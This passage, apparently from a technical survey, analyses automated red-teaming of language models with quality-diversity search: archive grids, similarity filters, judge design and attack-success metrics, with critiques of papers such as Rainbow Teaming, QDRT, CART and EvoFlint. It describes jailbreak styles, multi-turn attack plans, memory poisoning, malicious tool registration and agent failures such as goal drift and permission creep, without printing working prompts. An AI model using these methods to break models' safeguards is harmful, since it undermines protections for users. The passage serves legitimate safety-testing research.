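### Near-copies in different cells

Rainbow Teaming's similarity filter discards a child prompt whose wording overlaps too much with its parent's. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search three times with the filter and three times without it, then measured how similar the prompts in the finished archives were.

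| Measure | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 99% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

Lower values mean more variety on every measure except ASR. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and BERTScore compares embeddings of their words. The compression ratio is the archive's original size divided by its size after compression with gzip, which shortens repeated passages. Gzip shrank the archive to about a sixth of its size without the filter and a third with it.

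The filter uses BLEU, so the lower self-BLEU is partly by design. The other three measures use different formulas and also indicate more variety. BERTScore changed least, which may mean that the archives differed less in meaning than in wording, although BERTScore is often high even for unrelated texts.

Removing the filter raised ASR because the search could then reuse its best prompts in many cells. Suppose a role play about fraud succeeds and becomes the parent for a slang attack about cybercrime. The mutator changes a few words, and the new prompt also succeeds and is stored in the new cell. In an archive of 100, a prompt with one copy is the parent in 1% of iterations and a prompt with ten copies in 10%, so each success makes the prompt spread faster.

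Competition within cells normally protects weak but unusual solutions, but it does not here, because near-copies of one strong attack can enter each cell and beat the weaker attack stored there. Accurate labels would only partly solve the problem, since one prompt can use both role play and slang, and one request can involve both fraud and cybercrime.

Samvelyan and colleagues point out that such copies can be informative. If one prompt works in every category after small edits, the target has a general weakness. But a tester needs only a few copies to learn this, and learns little about other weaknesses from the rest.

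The filter doesn't depend on the grid, so a search without cells could use one too. In the earlier comparison, PAIR's prompts overlapped more than Rainbow Teaming's, but without the filter, the archive's self-BLEU is 0.79, no better than PAIR's 0.74. Self-BLEU usually rises with the number of prompts because each has more others to match, so the archive's 100 prompts should have scored lower than PAIR's 2,000. This comparison is rough because PAIR's prompts covered 100 specific behaviors and the archive's covered ten broad risk categories. Still, it provides no evidence that labeled cells alone make the wording more varied.

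### Reusing stored questions

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested whether drawing parents from the archive affects variety, using trivia questions instead of attacks. They searched for questions that Llama 2-chat 7B answers incorrectly and sorted them by topic, question word and length. A judge compared the model's answers with reference answers from the 70-billion-parameter version.

The control generated every question from scratch, but its questions still competed for cells in the same archive. The full method filled 97% of the cells and the control filled 90%. Many of the cells the control left empty were for short questions. Mean fitness was 0.91 for the full method and 0.79 for the control.

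The full method's questions also overlapped less (a self-BLEU of 0.50 compared with 0.60), even though they were derived from one another. This is probably because a model that starts from scratch tends to repeat similar questions, while varied parents give it different starting points. The similarity filter might also have contributed, if it was on in this test, because it can only reject questions that have a parent.

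Self-BLEU does not depend on the descriptors, so this is evidence of variety beyond what the grid measures. It supports using stored solutions as parents, but it doesn't show what the grid itself contributes, because both methods had the same grid.

### MAP-Elites against searches without an archive

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares MAP-Elites with methods that have no archive. It describes each prompt by how indirectly it makes its request and how much authority its writer claims. GPT-5-Mini scores both features from 0 to 1. Dividing each scale into 25 intervals gives a grid of 625 cells.

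Fitness is the highest score that two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, give the reply in any of ten categories of harm. A cell counts as failing if its fitness exceeds 0.5. Every method had 15,000 queries for each target. Besides PAIR, the comparison includes random prompts and TAP, which explores a tree of rewrites and drops unpromising branches.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: coverage | Llama 3 8B: failing cells | GPT-OSS-20B: coverage | GPT-OSS-20B: failing cells | GPT-5-Mini: coverage | GPT-5-Mini: failing cells |
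|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5% | 30 | 1% | 3 | 9% | 0 |
| TAP | 42% | 255 | 26% | 68 | 30% | 0 |
| PAIR | 61% | 291 | 63% | 73 | 59% | 0 |
| MAP-Elites | 63% | 370 | 36% | 146 | 72% | 0 |

The comparison also included GCG, which optimizes a string of text added to the end of a prompt, but at least one of the numbers reported for it on Llama 3 8B must be wrong. Its coverage of 7.2% equals 45 cells, yet the same row lists 173 failing cells.

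An archive was not necessary for reaching many parts of the map. PAIR, which has no archive, nearly matched MAP-Elites in coverage on Llama 3 8B and covered far more cells on GPT-OSS-20B. MAP-Elites had a clear lead in coverage only on GPT-5-Mini, where neither method found a failure.

MAP-Elites did better than PAIR at finding serious failures, with 27% more failing cells on Llama 3 8B and twice as many on GPT-OSS-20B. On GPT-OSS-20B, 64% of the cells MAP-Elites filled were failing, compared with 18% of PAIR's. One would expect MAP-Elites to do well on this measure because it keeps replacing weak elites throughout the grid.

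Munshi and colleagues attribute most of the coverage to MAP-Elites because random prompts filled so few cells. But their random control lacks both the archive and repeated rewriting. PAIR rewrites prompts without an archive and still covered 61% of the grid on Llama 3 8B. Most of the difference between random prompts (5%) and MAP-Elites (63%) therefore seems to come from rewriting.

The differences between individual results may also be partly luck. In a separate test on five other models, with three runs each and fewer queries, MAP-Elites filled an average of 27.9% of the cells for Mistral Large 3 (standard deviation 12.8 percentage points), and an average of 146 cells were failing (standard deviation 77). Results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied much less. When results vary as much as Mistral's, a two-point gap in coverage is not meaningful, and even a twofold difference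 in failing cells would need several runs to confirm.

### What the map measures

Coverage in this experiment is an imperfect measure of prompt variety. The descriptors depend only on the prompt, so the same random prompts should fill the same cells for every target, but they filled 33 cells for Llama 3 8B and five for GPT-OSS-20B. A likely reason is a setting that seems to admit a prompt to an empty cell only if its fitness is at least 0.05. GPT-OSS-20B's low coverage may therefore reflect replies with almost no harmful content rather than a lack of varied prompts.

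MAP-Elites had its highest coverage on GPT-5-Mini but found no failing cells there, so coverage doesn't measure the variety of failures either. No method, including random prompts, got a fitness above 0.50 on this model. The judges' yes-or-no votes seem to make up half of each score and their probability ratings the other half. If so, any reply that both judges vote safe can score at most 0.5, which would explain why every method reached the same ceiling.

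The intervals are only 0.04 wide, which could also inflate coverage. If GPT-5-Mini's scores for the same prompt varied by 0.05 in either direction on both axes, repeated scoring could place the prompt in three or four intervals on each axis, or 9 to 16 cells. Light paraphrases of a single attack could then look like a cluster of different failures.

A tendency to give round scores could also create patterns on the map. Four of the 25 intervals contain no multiple of 0.05, including those from 0.36 to 0.40, 0.56 to 0.60 and 0.76 to 0.80. A model that mostly gives such multiples as scores would place few prompts in those intervals, so the elites there would have faced less competition. Munshi and colleagues found narrow bands of lower fitness for Llama 3 8B at authority levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. They interpret the bands as thresholds in how the target recognizes authority, but round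 scoring could have produced some of them.

The setup also favors MAP-Elites on this grid. Half of its mutations shift a prompt along one of the two axes, and GPT-5-Mini both rewrites the prompts and scores their positions. The other methods were not designed around these axes. This advantage makes PAIR's coverage more impressive and MAP-Elites' lead in failing cells harder to interpret.

### Training attackers to fill requested cells

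In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) use a grid to train attackers. (This is not the group that studied repeated paraphrasing.) The grid in their method, QDRT, combines 14 risk categories with 11 attack styles, which gives 154 cells. The styles are Rainbow Teaming's ten plus a plain request.

The attackers are copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They first learn from a set of existing attacks, each labeled with its category and style, to write an attack of a requested kind. In the second stage, reinforcement learning makes the attacks more effective. The training program picks a cell, asks an attacker for a prompt that belongs there, and sends the prompt to the target. The reward for prompt $x$, requested for category $c$ and style $s$, is

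$$r(c,s,x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\,p(c \mid x,y)\; p(s \mid x)\; r(x,y)\,\right]$$

Here $y$ is the target's reply, $r(x,y)$ is the probability that the reply is unsafe, and $\mathbb{E}_y$ averages over possible replies. The other two terms are the probabilities, according to classifiers, that the attack belongs to the requested category and style. Suppose an attack has a 0.9 probability of an unsafe reply and a 0.8 probability of matching the category. Its reward is 0.68 if its probability of matching the style is 0.95, but only 0.04 if that probability is 0.05. An attacker that uses the same role play for every request therefore gets little reward when a different style is requested.

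QDRT stores attacks in a buffer with a separate compartment for each cell and reuses them in training. When a compartment is full, a new attack replaces the least harmful one there only if the new attack is more harmful. QDRT also divides the styles among four attackers. Every 400 steps, it reassigns the styles, giving each attacker those it writes most often while keeping the shares roughly equal.

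Wang and colleagues compared QDRT with two other ways of training an attacker, REINFORCE (a standard reinforcement-learning method) and a GFlowNet. They gave the three methods the same number of evaluations and training steps, and ran each five times. They also tested Rainbow Teaming, Ruby Teaming and attackers that had completed only the first stage of training. The table gives coverage, with the QD-score in parentheses. The highest possible QD-score is 154.

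| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% (32.1) | 66% (53.2) | 46% (60.0) |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% (45.5) | 82% (74.8) | 54% (64.6) |
| First stage, no cell requested | 60% (52.2) | 69% (51.9) | 73% (80.0) |
| First stage, cell requested | 75% (64.0) | 83% (66.3) | 82% (101.1) |
| REINFORCE | 58% (64.2) | 58% (63.9) | 68% (81.2) |
| GFlowNet | 74% (80.2) | 75% (77.0) | 80% (101.3) |
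| QDRT | 96% (102.2) | 98% (93.9) | 98% (130.2) |

Wang and colleagues report improvements of 25.97% in QD-score and 27.63% in coverage over the best earlier methods. These figures match QDRT's relative gains over the GFlowNet, averaged across the three targets. In absolute terms, coverage rose by 18 to 23 percentage points.

Nearly all of QDRT's gain in QD-score over the GFlowNet came from filling more cells, which are combinations of category and style. Its attacks were about as harmful as the GFlowNet's on average. Dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells gives an average fitness of about 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for the GFlowNet on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.62 and 0.67 on Gemma 2 9B, and 0.86 and 0.82 on Qwen2.5 7B.

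Attackers trained only in the first stage covered 9 to 15 percentage points more of the grid when they learned to write for requested cells. Their coverage then matched or exceeded the GFlowNet's on all three targets, without reinforcement learning or an archive. The results for these attackers don't include the spread across runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

Storing attacks by cell also increased coverage and QD-score in a test on three smaller targets. Wang and colleagues trained several attackers with the ordinary GFlowNet method, first with a single shared buffer and then with a separate compartment for each cell. This is one of the cleaner tests of a grid because it changes how attacks are stored but keeps the training objective the same. Requesting particular cells during training increased coverage and QD-score further. Wang and colleagues plot these results but don't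 list the numbers.

The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is less even, because Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming started from raw attacks that covered 11% to 13% of the grid, while QDRT's attackers learned from a set that PAIR had already improved and that covered 32% to 37%. Rainbow Teaming usually reaches 100% coverage by its own labels, but its coverage was well below that here. Classifiers assigned the finished prompts to cells, so attacks that missed their requested category or style no longer counted toward that category or style.

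### The circularity objection

QDRT's training reward includes the same kind of labels that later determine its coverage, so it can be expected to score well. Its 98% coverage is partly evidence that the training worked as intended.

Suppose two searches each find 20 different attacks, which are sorted into a grid by risk category and style. The first search's attacks each have a different combination of the two, so they fill 20 cells. The second search's attacks are all role plays about fraud, so they fill one cell, even though they differ in their characters, the order of their requests and the kind of mistake they exploit. The second set may be as varied as the first, but the grid doesn't measure the ways in which its attacks differ.

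The objection matters less if the categories are what the developer needs to test. If a company must know how its model behaves in 14 risk categories, a search that reaches all 14 is more useful than one that misses some, and coverage directly measures how many it reaches. The objection applies when someone takes high coverage as proof that the attacks are varied in general.

GPT-4.1 labeled the attack styles during both training and evaluation, so QDRT might have learned to exploit GPT-4.1's mistakes. To check this, Wang and colleagues relabeled the finished prompts with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had played no part in training. QDRT's average lead over the GFlowNet in QD-score was then about 29%, compared with 26% before, so the lead doesn't depend on GPT-4.1's particular errors. QDRT's prompts written for Gemma 2 9B also did better than the other methods' prompts on five larger models, including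 GPT-5-Chat.

Both checks still use the same 154 cells, and the new labels apply only to style. Llama Guard 3 supplied the harm scores and risk labels throughout. Munshi and colleagues likewise base their comparison on counts of filled or failing cells on their own map. The text-similarity measures in the Rainbow Teaming experiments are more independent, but none of those experiments isolates the grid's effect. PAIR had no archive, but it also differed from Rainbow Teaming in its use of styles, the similarity filter and the number of attempts.

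Research outside red teaming offers some evidence. *EliteReplay* (2026) trains a model on an archive built by QD search and, for comparison, on independent samples from the same model, with an equal generation budget for each. A problem counts as solved if at least one of 128 attempts succeeds. Training on the QD archive raised the share of problems solved by 8 to 9 percentage points over training on the independent samples on BIRD and Spider, two tests of writing database queries. This measure doesn't use the archive's cells, so circularity can't explain the gain. However, the control had neither a grid nor repeated mutation, so the gain could come from either.

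*LEVI* (2026) checks an archive's variety with text embeddings that are separate from the archive's axes. In a scheduling task, an archive with weaker axes had 77% of its elites in two families of similar solutions, while the full method's elites were spread across four of five families. So explicit axes can produce variety that a separate measure detects, but the choice of axes matters.

A growing archive can also stop becoming more varied. *QD-Rec* (2026) reports that, in a search for recommendations, the archive kept growing but the average distance between its entries changed little after about 100 evaluations. New entries seem to have filled gaps within the range already explored. Groups based on similarity have the same limitation. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) found that preserving more groups did not reliably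 make the best prompts more varied.

The mutator still matters when there is an archive. In a search for competing programs, *DEI* (2026) found that several different models working together explored more novel niches than several copies of one model, with the same total number of model calls. This suggests that an archive alone does not overcome a model's tendencies.

The evidence so far suggests that explicit axes reduce repetition, largely because they change what the model is asked to write. Storing the attacks then preserves rare successes and gives the search varied starting points. But the axes don't prevent near-copies from spreading between cells, and it is unclear how much the grid adds beyond a list of requests.

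A fair test would compare two searches that use the same list of categories and styles and request each combination equally often. One search would store the best attack for each combination. The other would keep a single pool of its best attacks, regardless of category, and draw parents from that pool. Both would use the same mutator, starting prompts, similarity filter and number of calls to the target and judge.

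A tester would compare the same number of successful attacks from each search, with a judge that neither search had used deciding which attacks succeeded. People could then group the attacks by strategy without knowing which search had produced them, or a classifier could sort them on axes withheld from both searches. The test would need several runs because coverage can vary widely between them. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Ruby Teaming's coverage of Qwen2.5 7B had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across runs, which is larger than most of the differences between methods that the test would try to detect.

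## How the choice of descriptors limits what is found

A failure can be missing from a finished archive because the stored solutions cannot express it, because the judge does not count it as a failure, or because the descriptors put it in the same cell as a more severe one. Adding descriptor axes helps only in the third case.

### Representation, judge and descriptors

A search's representation, the form in which it stores solutions, limits what it can find. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Microsoft's AI Red Team tested, which accepts both text and images. The model usually refused to produce illegal content when the instructions came as text, but often complied when they appeared inside an image. A search that stores only text can't find this weakness, however many axes it has. Mitra's templates are similarly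 limited to a single message, so they miss any failure that develops over a conversation.

The judge also limits what the search can find. Rainbow Teaming's judge picks the more unsafe of two replies, so a model's refusal to tell a patient the usual dose of a common painkiller looks safe, even though it is also a failure. Adding a row for excessive refusals wouldn't help, because the judge would still pick any harmful reply over a refusal.

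A broader definition of failure can change the results considerably. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) started from 760 existing test cases, mostly harmful requests and malicious tasks. One language model rewrote them into new tests, and another judged the target's replies. The judge also counted false claims, misplaced confidence and unnecessary refusals as failures. These categories had high failure rates, while tests of whether the target could be talked out of its restrictions had one of the lowest.

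Judges also differ in what they accept as evidence of a failure. When GPT-5.5 wrote the tests and Kimi K2.6 was the target, the failure rate was 28% with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge and 77% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Some of this gap may come from differences in the tests, because each judge's verdicts influenced which tests GPT-5.5 wrote next.

Descriptors matter once the search can express a failure and the judge recognizes it. They determine which other attacks it has to beat.

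### Two failures in one cell

Suppose an archive has a cell for fraud and role play, and the search finds two attacks that belong there. In the first, someone asks the target to play a criminal, and the target writes a convincing scam. In the second, the target is playing a bank's assistant and assures a worried customer that a fraudulent payment request is genuine. The judge gives the first a severity of 0.9 and the second 0.7. The two failures have little in common beyond their labels, and a developer would probably fix them in different ways.

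The archive ends up with only the first attack, regardless of which one the search finds first. Coverage is the same as it would be without the second attack, so the loss doesn't show in the results. The discarded attack also can't become a parent. In a full archive of 100 cells, each elite is the parent in about 1% of iterations, so over 2,000 iterations the search could lose about 20 attempts to build on the discarded attack. Some of those attempts might have led to similar failures in other categories, such as false reassurance about a medical symptom.

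Adding an axis for whether the person writing to the target means harm would put the two attacks in separate cells. Both would stay in the archive and could be used as parents, and their combined contribution to the QD-score would rise from 0.9 to 1.6.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose, and that most safety research overlooks such accidents. Rainbow Teaming's judge receives the replies but not the prompts, so it can't take this difference into account.

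Storing several attacks in each cell, as RainbowPlus does, can also keep both. But if a cell holds at most ten attacks, ten close variants of the scam request with scores above 0.7 would still push out the bank assistant's mistake.

### What another axis costs

Each new axis multiplies the number of cells. With $k$ axes, $b$ bins on each and $N$ evaluations, the average number of attempts per cell is

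$$\frac{N}{b^k}$$

The table uses 10 bins per axis and 2,000 evaluations. The last two columns are calculated for a search that spreads its attempts evenly, with a 10% chance of success per attempt.

| Axes | Cells | Attempts per cell | Chance that a cell gets a working attack | Expected cells with a working attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 88% | 88 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2 | 19% | 190 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 2% | 200 |

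The largest grid, with four axes, stores the most working attacks because two successes never compete for the same cell. But no cell gets a second attempt, so there is no selection, and the search stores whatever the mutator writes. At least 80% of the cells stay empty, which is not evidence about the target because the search never tried them. Keeping 20 attempts per cell would take 200,000 evaluations.

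Rainbow Teaming's budget of at least 32,000 candidates per run is larger than the budget assumed in the table. It would allow 32 attempts per cell with three axes and about three attempts with four axes. A third axis would also require a third rewrite, raising the model calls per iteration from seven to eight.

The number of bins matters as much as the number of axes. The two-valued axis in the fraud example would only halve the attempts per cell, from 20 to 10. Testers can also remove cells that serve no purpose. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that smaller models may be unable to read encoded text, so testing them with advanced encodings is probably a waste of resources. Removing that column would free its attempts for the rest of the grid.

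### When the search requests only named categories

Because Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first, its categories influence what the mutator writes as well as where the search stores it. For example, the mutator is never told to use flattery if flattery isn't on the list of styles. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen features determine which kinds of diversity the method prioritizes, particularly because those features also direct the mutator.

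Later methods enforce their lists more strictly. Ferret's filter and QDRT's reward would both disfavor an attack that causes only an unlisted kind of harm, even if that harm is severe.

Rainbow Teaming's categories are arguably loose enough to let it find failures nobody planned for. An attack that misses its requested style can still take that style's cell in the archive and become a parent for other attacks. After several rewrites, the search may reach a kind of attack that nobody listed.

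Two results provide some evidence for this. Near-copies spread through Rainbow Teaming's archive without the similarity filter, and some attacks in Pala and colleagues' runs were apparently miscategorized. However, both results mostly concern movement between listed categories, and neither experiment included a count of failures that fit no listed category.

Rainbow Teaming's original results suggest that few of its stored attacks could have produced only unplanned harms. Llama Guard judged that 95% of the attacks stored against Llama 2-chat 7B produced a reply that violated the assigned risk category. If those labels are right, at most about five of the 100 cells could hold an attack whose harm lay entirely outside its category. More of the attacks could have used unplanned styles, because the search didn't check style.

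### Changing only the descriptors

A direct test of how descriptors limit what is found would run the same search with different axes and compare the failures. The red-teaming experiments by Samvelyan, Munshi, Wang and their colleagues don't isolate this effect. Samvelyan and colleagues, for example, used different grids for safety, trivia and cybersecurity, but they also changed the task and how they judged success.

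Robotics offers closer comparisons. In maze experiments by Pugh and colleagues, for example, the choice of descriptors affected how often the search found the exit.

*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) compared descriptors on six simulated movement tasks. One search used descriptors written by experts, such as how often each foot touches the ground. Three others used the same QD algorithm with descriptors that a program derived from the robots' behavior. It then sorted every search's solutions into the experts' grid and calculated the QD-score there, averaging over three runs.

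AutoQD's own descriptors scored higher than the experts' descriptors on all six tasks, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.4. This is surprising, because only the search with the experts' descriptors was designed to fill the grid used for scoring. Perhaps AutoQD kept useful stepping stones that the other search discarded because they fell into the same cell, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

Automatically derived descriptors were not always better than the experts'. The descriptors from another method, LSTM-Aurora, did better on three tasks and worse on the other three. On a task with a four-legged robot, they scored about a tenth as high.

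AutoQD also missed some gaits on a two-legged walking task, namely those in which the robot fully lifts its legs. Its descriptors seemed to overemphasize the feet. The experts' descriptors did slightly better on this task, averaging 10.2 to AutoQD's 8.4 on the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct behaviors without using the grid. However, AutoQD's result varied widely between runs. The Vendi score used a representation of behavior much like AutoQD's, so any bias in the measure should have favored AutoQD.

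These results are strong evidence that descriptors affect what a QD search finds, but a tester can't use them to estimate how many failures a particular grid of attacks will miss. A language model's reply has no record as complete as a simulator's log of a robot's every position and movement, and people may disagree about which features of the reply matter.

### The axes that published systems use

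Most published archives sort attacks by the kind of harm, the way of asking for it, or both. The table also includes CART's matrix, which labels tests but doesn't make them compete for cells.

| System | Axes | Cells | Differences the axes don't record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming, safety | risk category, attack style | 100 | whether the user means harm |
| Rainbow Teaming, cybersecurity | cyberattack tactic, prompt length | 100 | style of persuasion |
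| QDRT | risk category, attack style | 154 | whether the user means harm |
| Mitra's search | strategy, encoding, prompt length | 216 | kind of harm |
| CART | risk category, capability tested | 108 | attack strategy, which CART chooses separately |

The map in *Manifold of Failure*, with its axes for indirectness and authority, also merges all kinds of harm.

None of these grids has an axis for the length of the interaction, the number of agents involved or the delay before harm occurs. Adding one wouldn't be enough for a search that stores single prompts. On an axis for the number of turns in a conversation, for example, every attack would land in the first bin. The search would first have to change what it stores, as RedTWIZ did by storing whole conversations.

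Finding delayed harm also requires a judge that evaluates more than the first reply. Suppose an assistant saves a false instruction in its memory and acts on it a week later. A judge that scores only the first reply would miss the harm and give the attack a low score. The search would then probably discard it, even if the grid has a column for delayed harm.

CART covers some of these failures with its risk categories instead of separate axes. Its 12 categories include goal drift, where an agent pursues a subgoal that departs from what the user wanted, and permission creep, where an agent takes on more authority than it needs. Zhang and colleagues note that such failures may appear only when a model uses tools or works through several steps.

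The other axis lists nine capabilities, including reasoning, factual accuracy and proper use of tools. Each test gets one main risk category and one main capability. Using both labels can separate failures that a list of risks alone would group together. For instance, a model may follow malicious instructions hidden in a document because it doesn't correctly prioritize instructions from different sources, or because its safeguards fail in another language.

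A model's results can differ widely by capability. In the tests derived from the 760 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an average risk score of 3.5 out of 5 across languages, but 0 on tool use. An overall average would hide this difference. Zhang and colleagues warn that small differences may not be reliable when the number of tests behind each score isn't given, and that a score of 0 doesn't prove a model is safe.

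The list of capabilities also makes gaps in testing visible. Seven target models and nine capabilities make 63 combinations. The original benchmark prompts produced results for 26 of them, and CART's new tests produced results for 62. But testers can see gaps only in the capabilities listed. If the list omitted languages, the results would not show that nobody had tested them.

CART keeps every test, so it would keep both fraud attacks in the earlier example. The lower-scoring one might still have little influence on later tests, because the model that writes them is given short descriptions of recent and high-scoring tests.

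CART's choice of what to test next can narrow the search too. After an initial pass through all the risk categories, it often chooses a category by drawing a random number for each one and taking the highest:

$$\theta_r \sim \text{Beta}(f_r + 1,\; n_r - f_r + 1)$$

Here $n_r$ is the number of tests in category $r$ and $f_r$ is the number of failures found. A category with eight failures in ten tests has an average draw of 0.75, while one with no failures in ten tests averages 0.08. CART therefore favors categories where the target has already failed, whereas Rainbow Teaming favors cells without a strong attack. In CART's tests of tool-using agents, registration of malicious tools dominated both the tests and the failures.

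CART partly compensates by requiring new tests to differ from earlier ones in features such as language, persona, format or length of interaction. It lists nine such features but creates no cells for them. Making each feature an axis with only two values would multiply the number of cells by 512. Without a cell for each combination, however, CART may never try some of them.

### What testers report

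Human red teams also work from lists, which may narrow their testing. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, and argue in *Organization Matters* that taxonomies of harms and attacks can turn from flexible guides into "rigid scripts". One reason is that defenders who see the taxonomy beforehand can prepare for the attacks it lists.

The evidence for this claim is thin. It comes mainly from one outside expert, whose manager told the team to use their imaginations and avoid strategies already documented online, because engineers would presumably have fixed those weaknesses. This pushed the team away from the known categories, so the risk in its case was that nobody would check whether the known attacks still worked.

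The interviews provide better evidence about keyword lists. The same expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. A tester at a social media company said that the four people on their team each monitored a different set of keywords, and that their discussions didn't go beyond those keywords. Ren and colleagues warn that testing for compliance in this way can produce tunnel vision, because it covers only harms that regulators or managers have already recognized.

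Taxonomies can help testers compare and combine strategies and notice blind spots. CART's matrix has the same advantage.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose team had tested over 100 products by October 2024, argue that standard safety tests can measure only harms that people have already defined. They describe categories of harm that emerged during their own testing. For example, as models became more persuasive, the team investigated whether one could run scams. They connected a language model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software and built a working demonstration of a system that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim.

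Rainbow Teaming's axes already include fraud and scams, so this example doesn't show that they lack a necessary category. The archive would miss the spoken scam mainly because it stores single written prompts and because its judge doesn't assess whether a conversation would persuade someone.

The team's work on users in distress is a clearer case of missing descriptors. The testers posed as people who were grieving, seeking mental health advice or expressing an intention to harm themselves. Rainbow Teaming has a category for self-harm, but its attack styles describe ways to manipulate a model, not the user's state. A poor response to a grieving user could fall in the same cell as instructions for self-harm, and the judge would probably keep the instructions. At the time of the report, the team was still working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to define which responses are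 acceptable.

These accounts of experience have no comparison group, so they don't show how often a fixed list misses an important failure. They do suggest a way to choose the axes. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm a product could cause where people will use it, then working backwards to how it could happen. For a bank's assistant, this would mean listing false reassurance about a fraudulent payment before the search begins.

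## Archives without a fixed grid

Several systems keep the archive but loosen or remove the fixed grid. RainbowPlus removes the limit of one prompt per cell, EvoFlint drops the list of attack styles, and ToxSearch-S has no predefined cells. Each still needs a rule for what to keep, and in EvoFlint and ToxSearch-S that rule depends on a measure of similarity between attacks.

### Keeping every prompt above a threshold

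*RainbowPlus* uses the same ten-by-ten grid as Rainbow Teaming, but each of the 100 cells can hold any number of prompts. When the mutator writes new prompts for cell $z$, the search adds every prompt $x'$ whose fitness exceeds a threshold $\eta$:

$$G[z] \leftarrow G[z] \cup \{x' \mid f(x') > \eta\}$$

Here $G[z]$ is the set of prompts in the cell, and $\eta$ is 0.6 in the main experiments. A new prompt doesn't have to beat an earlier one, and nothing leaves the archive.

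After 1,000 iterations, the archives held an average of 6,370 to 10,418 prompts, depending on the target, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. The largest had about 104 prompts per cell. Across four targets and six sets of starting prompts, 40% to 89% of the stored prompts succeeded.

A hundred times as many prompts may not reveal more kinds of failure, since both archives distinguish the same 100 combinations of category and style. *RainbowPlus* measures variety in wording as 1 minus self-BLEU. This takes too much computation for thousands of prompts, so the paper reports it only for a reduced archive containing the highest-scoring prompt from each cell. On three targets, this archive was about as varied as Rainbow Teaming's, scoring 0.84 or 0.85 against 0.83 or 0.84. On Gemma 2 9B it was less varied, scoring 0.79 against 0.85. These scores don't show how much the thousands of other prompts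 differ from one another.

The stored prompts are likely to be repetitive. The 20 prompts from each iteration share one parent and one cell, and the pseudocode compares them only with that parent, so all 20 could enter the archive even if they were near-copies of each other. The search also picks parents evenly from all stored prompts, whereas MAP-Elites picks evenly from the filled cells. If one cell holds 400 prompts and another holds four, the first supplies parents 100 times as often. The search still chooses destination cells evenly, but most of its attempts start from the kinds of attack that are already most common in the archive.

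The number of stored prompts also depends on the settings. In tests with much smaller archives, raising $\eta$ from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the archive from 210 prompts to 102 and raised its ASR from 66% to 94%. Writing 30 prompts per iteration instead of 10 increased the archive from 120 prompts to 429, while its ASR fell from 91% to 87%.

On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the researchers used a fairer measure that counted each request at most once, however many prompts for it worked. *RainbowPlus* succeeded on 81% of requests, averaged over 12 target models, compared with 77% for the best of nine other methods. On GPT-4.1 Nano, it succeeded on only 6%, compared with 20.5% for that same method. A single style of attack could account for most of these successes, because the figures measure only how many requests the target grants.

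### Distances inside a risk category

Limiting similarity within each cell would address the repetition. Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) set such a limit in *EvoFlint* and drop the list of attack styles, arguing that attack styles in a conversation don't divide cleanly into categories. The only remaining fixed axis is the risk category, which has six values.

EvoFlint stores conversation plans. A plan consists of phases, each with an objective and a maximum number of turns, and a language model improvises the messages. Because a plan doesn't name a specific request, the search can reuse it for many requests in its category. Qiao and colleagues call EvoFlint the first QD system for multi-turn attacks, although RedTWIZ had adapted a grid to whole conversations the year before.

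Each plan is tried in three conversations of up to ten turns. Its fitness consists of two numbers, the share of conversations that end in a violation and the highest severity of any reply. A plan that gets partial compliance but never succeeds therefore ranks above one that the target always refuses, which lets the search improve plans before any of them succeed.

Peak severity is vulnerable to errors by the judge because it is the highest score among as many as 30 replies. If a judge wrongly gave the top score to 2% of harmless replies, and the errors were independent, a plan that produced 30 harmless replies would have a 45% chance of getting the top peak severity ($1 - 0.98^{30}$).

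Within a cell, EvoFlint compares plans by embeddings of their written descriptions. The novelty of a plan $s$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbors:

$$n(s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert e(s) - e(s_i) \rVert$$

Here $e(s)$ is the embedding of the description and $s_1, \dots, s_k$ are the neighbors. EvoFlint also ranks the plan's fitness against that of the same neighbors, much as Lehman and Stanley ranked each creature against others with similar bodies. A new plan enters the cell unless some plan already there is at least as good on both novelty and this rank and better on one of them. If the cell then holds more than 15 plans, EvoFlint removes the one with the worst combined rank.

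This rule tends to exclude copies. A near-copy of a successful plan has low novelty, so a more isolated plan that also outperforms its neighbors will keep it out. But a plan that is more novel than everything else in its cell always gets in, even if the target refuses it every time.

The archive for GPT-4o contained 39 strategies after five generations, with 4 to 10 in each cell. The search had generated 15 candidates per cell in each generation, or 450 in total. No cell had reached its limit of 15, so the removal rule probably never applied, and strategies were probably selected by the admission rule alone.

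Qiao and colleagues tested EvoFlint on 159 harmful behaviors from HarmBench against four targets. The strongest of six other methods was X-Teaming, which writes new conversation plans for each behavior and keeps no archive.

| Target | EvoFlint | X-Teaming |
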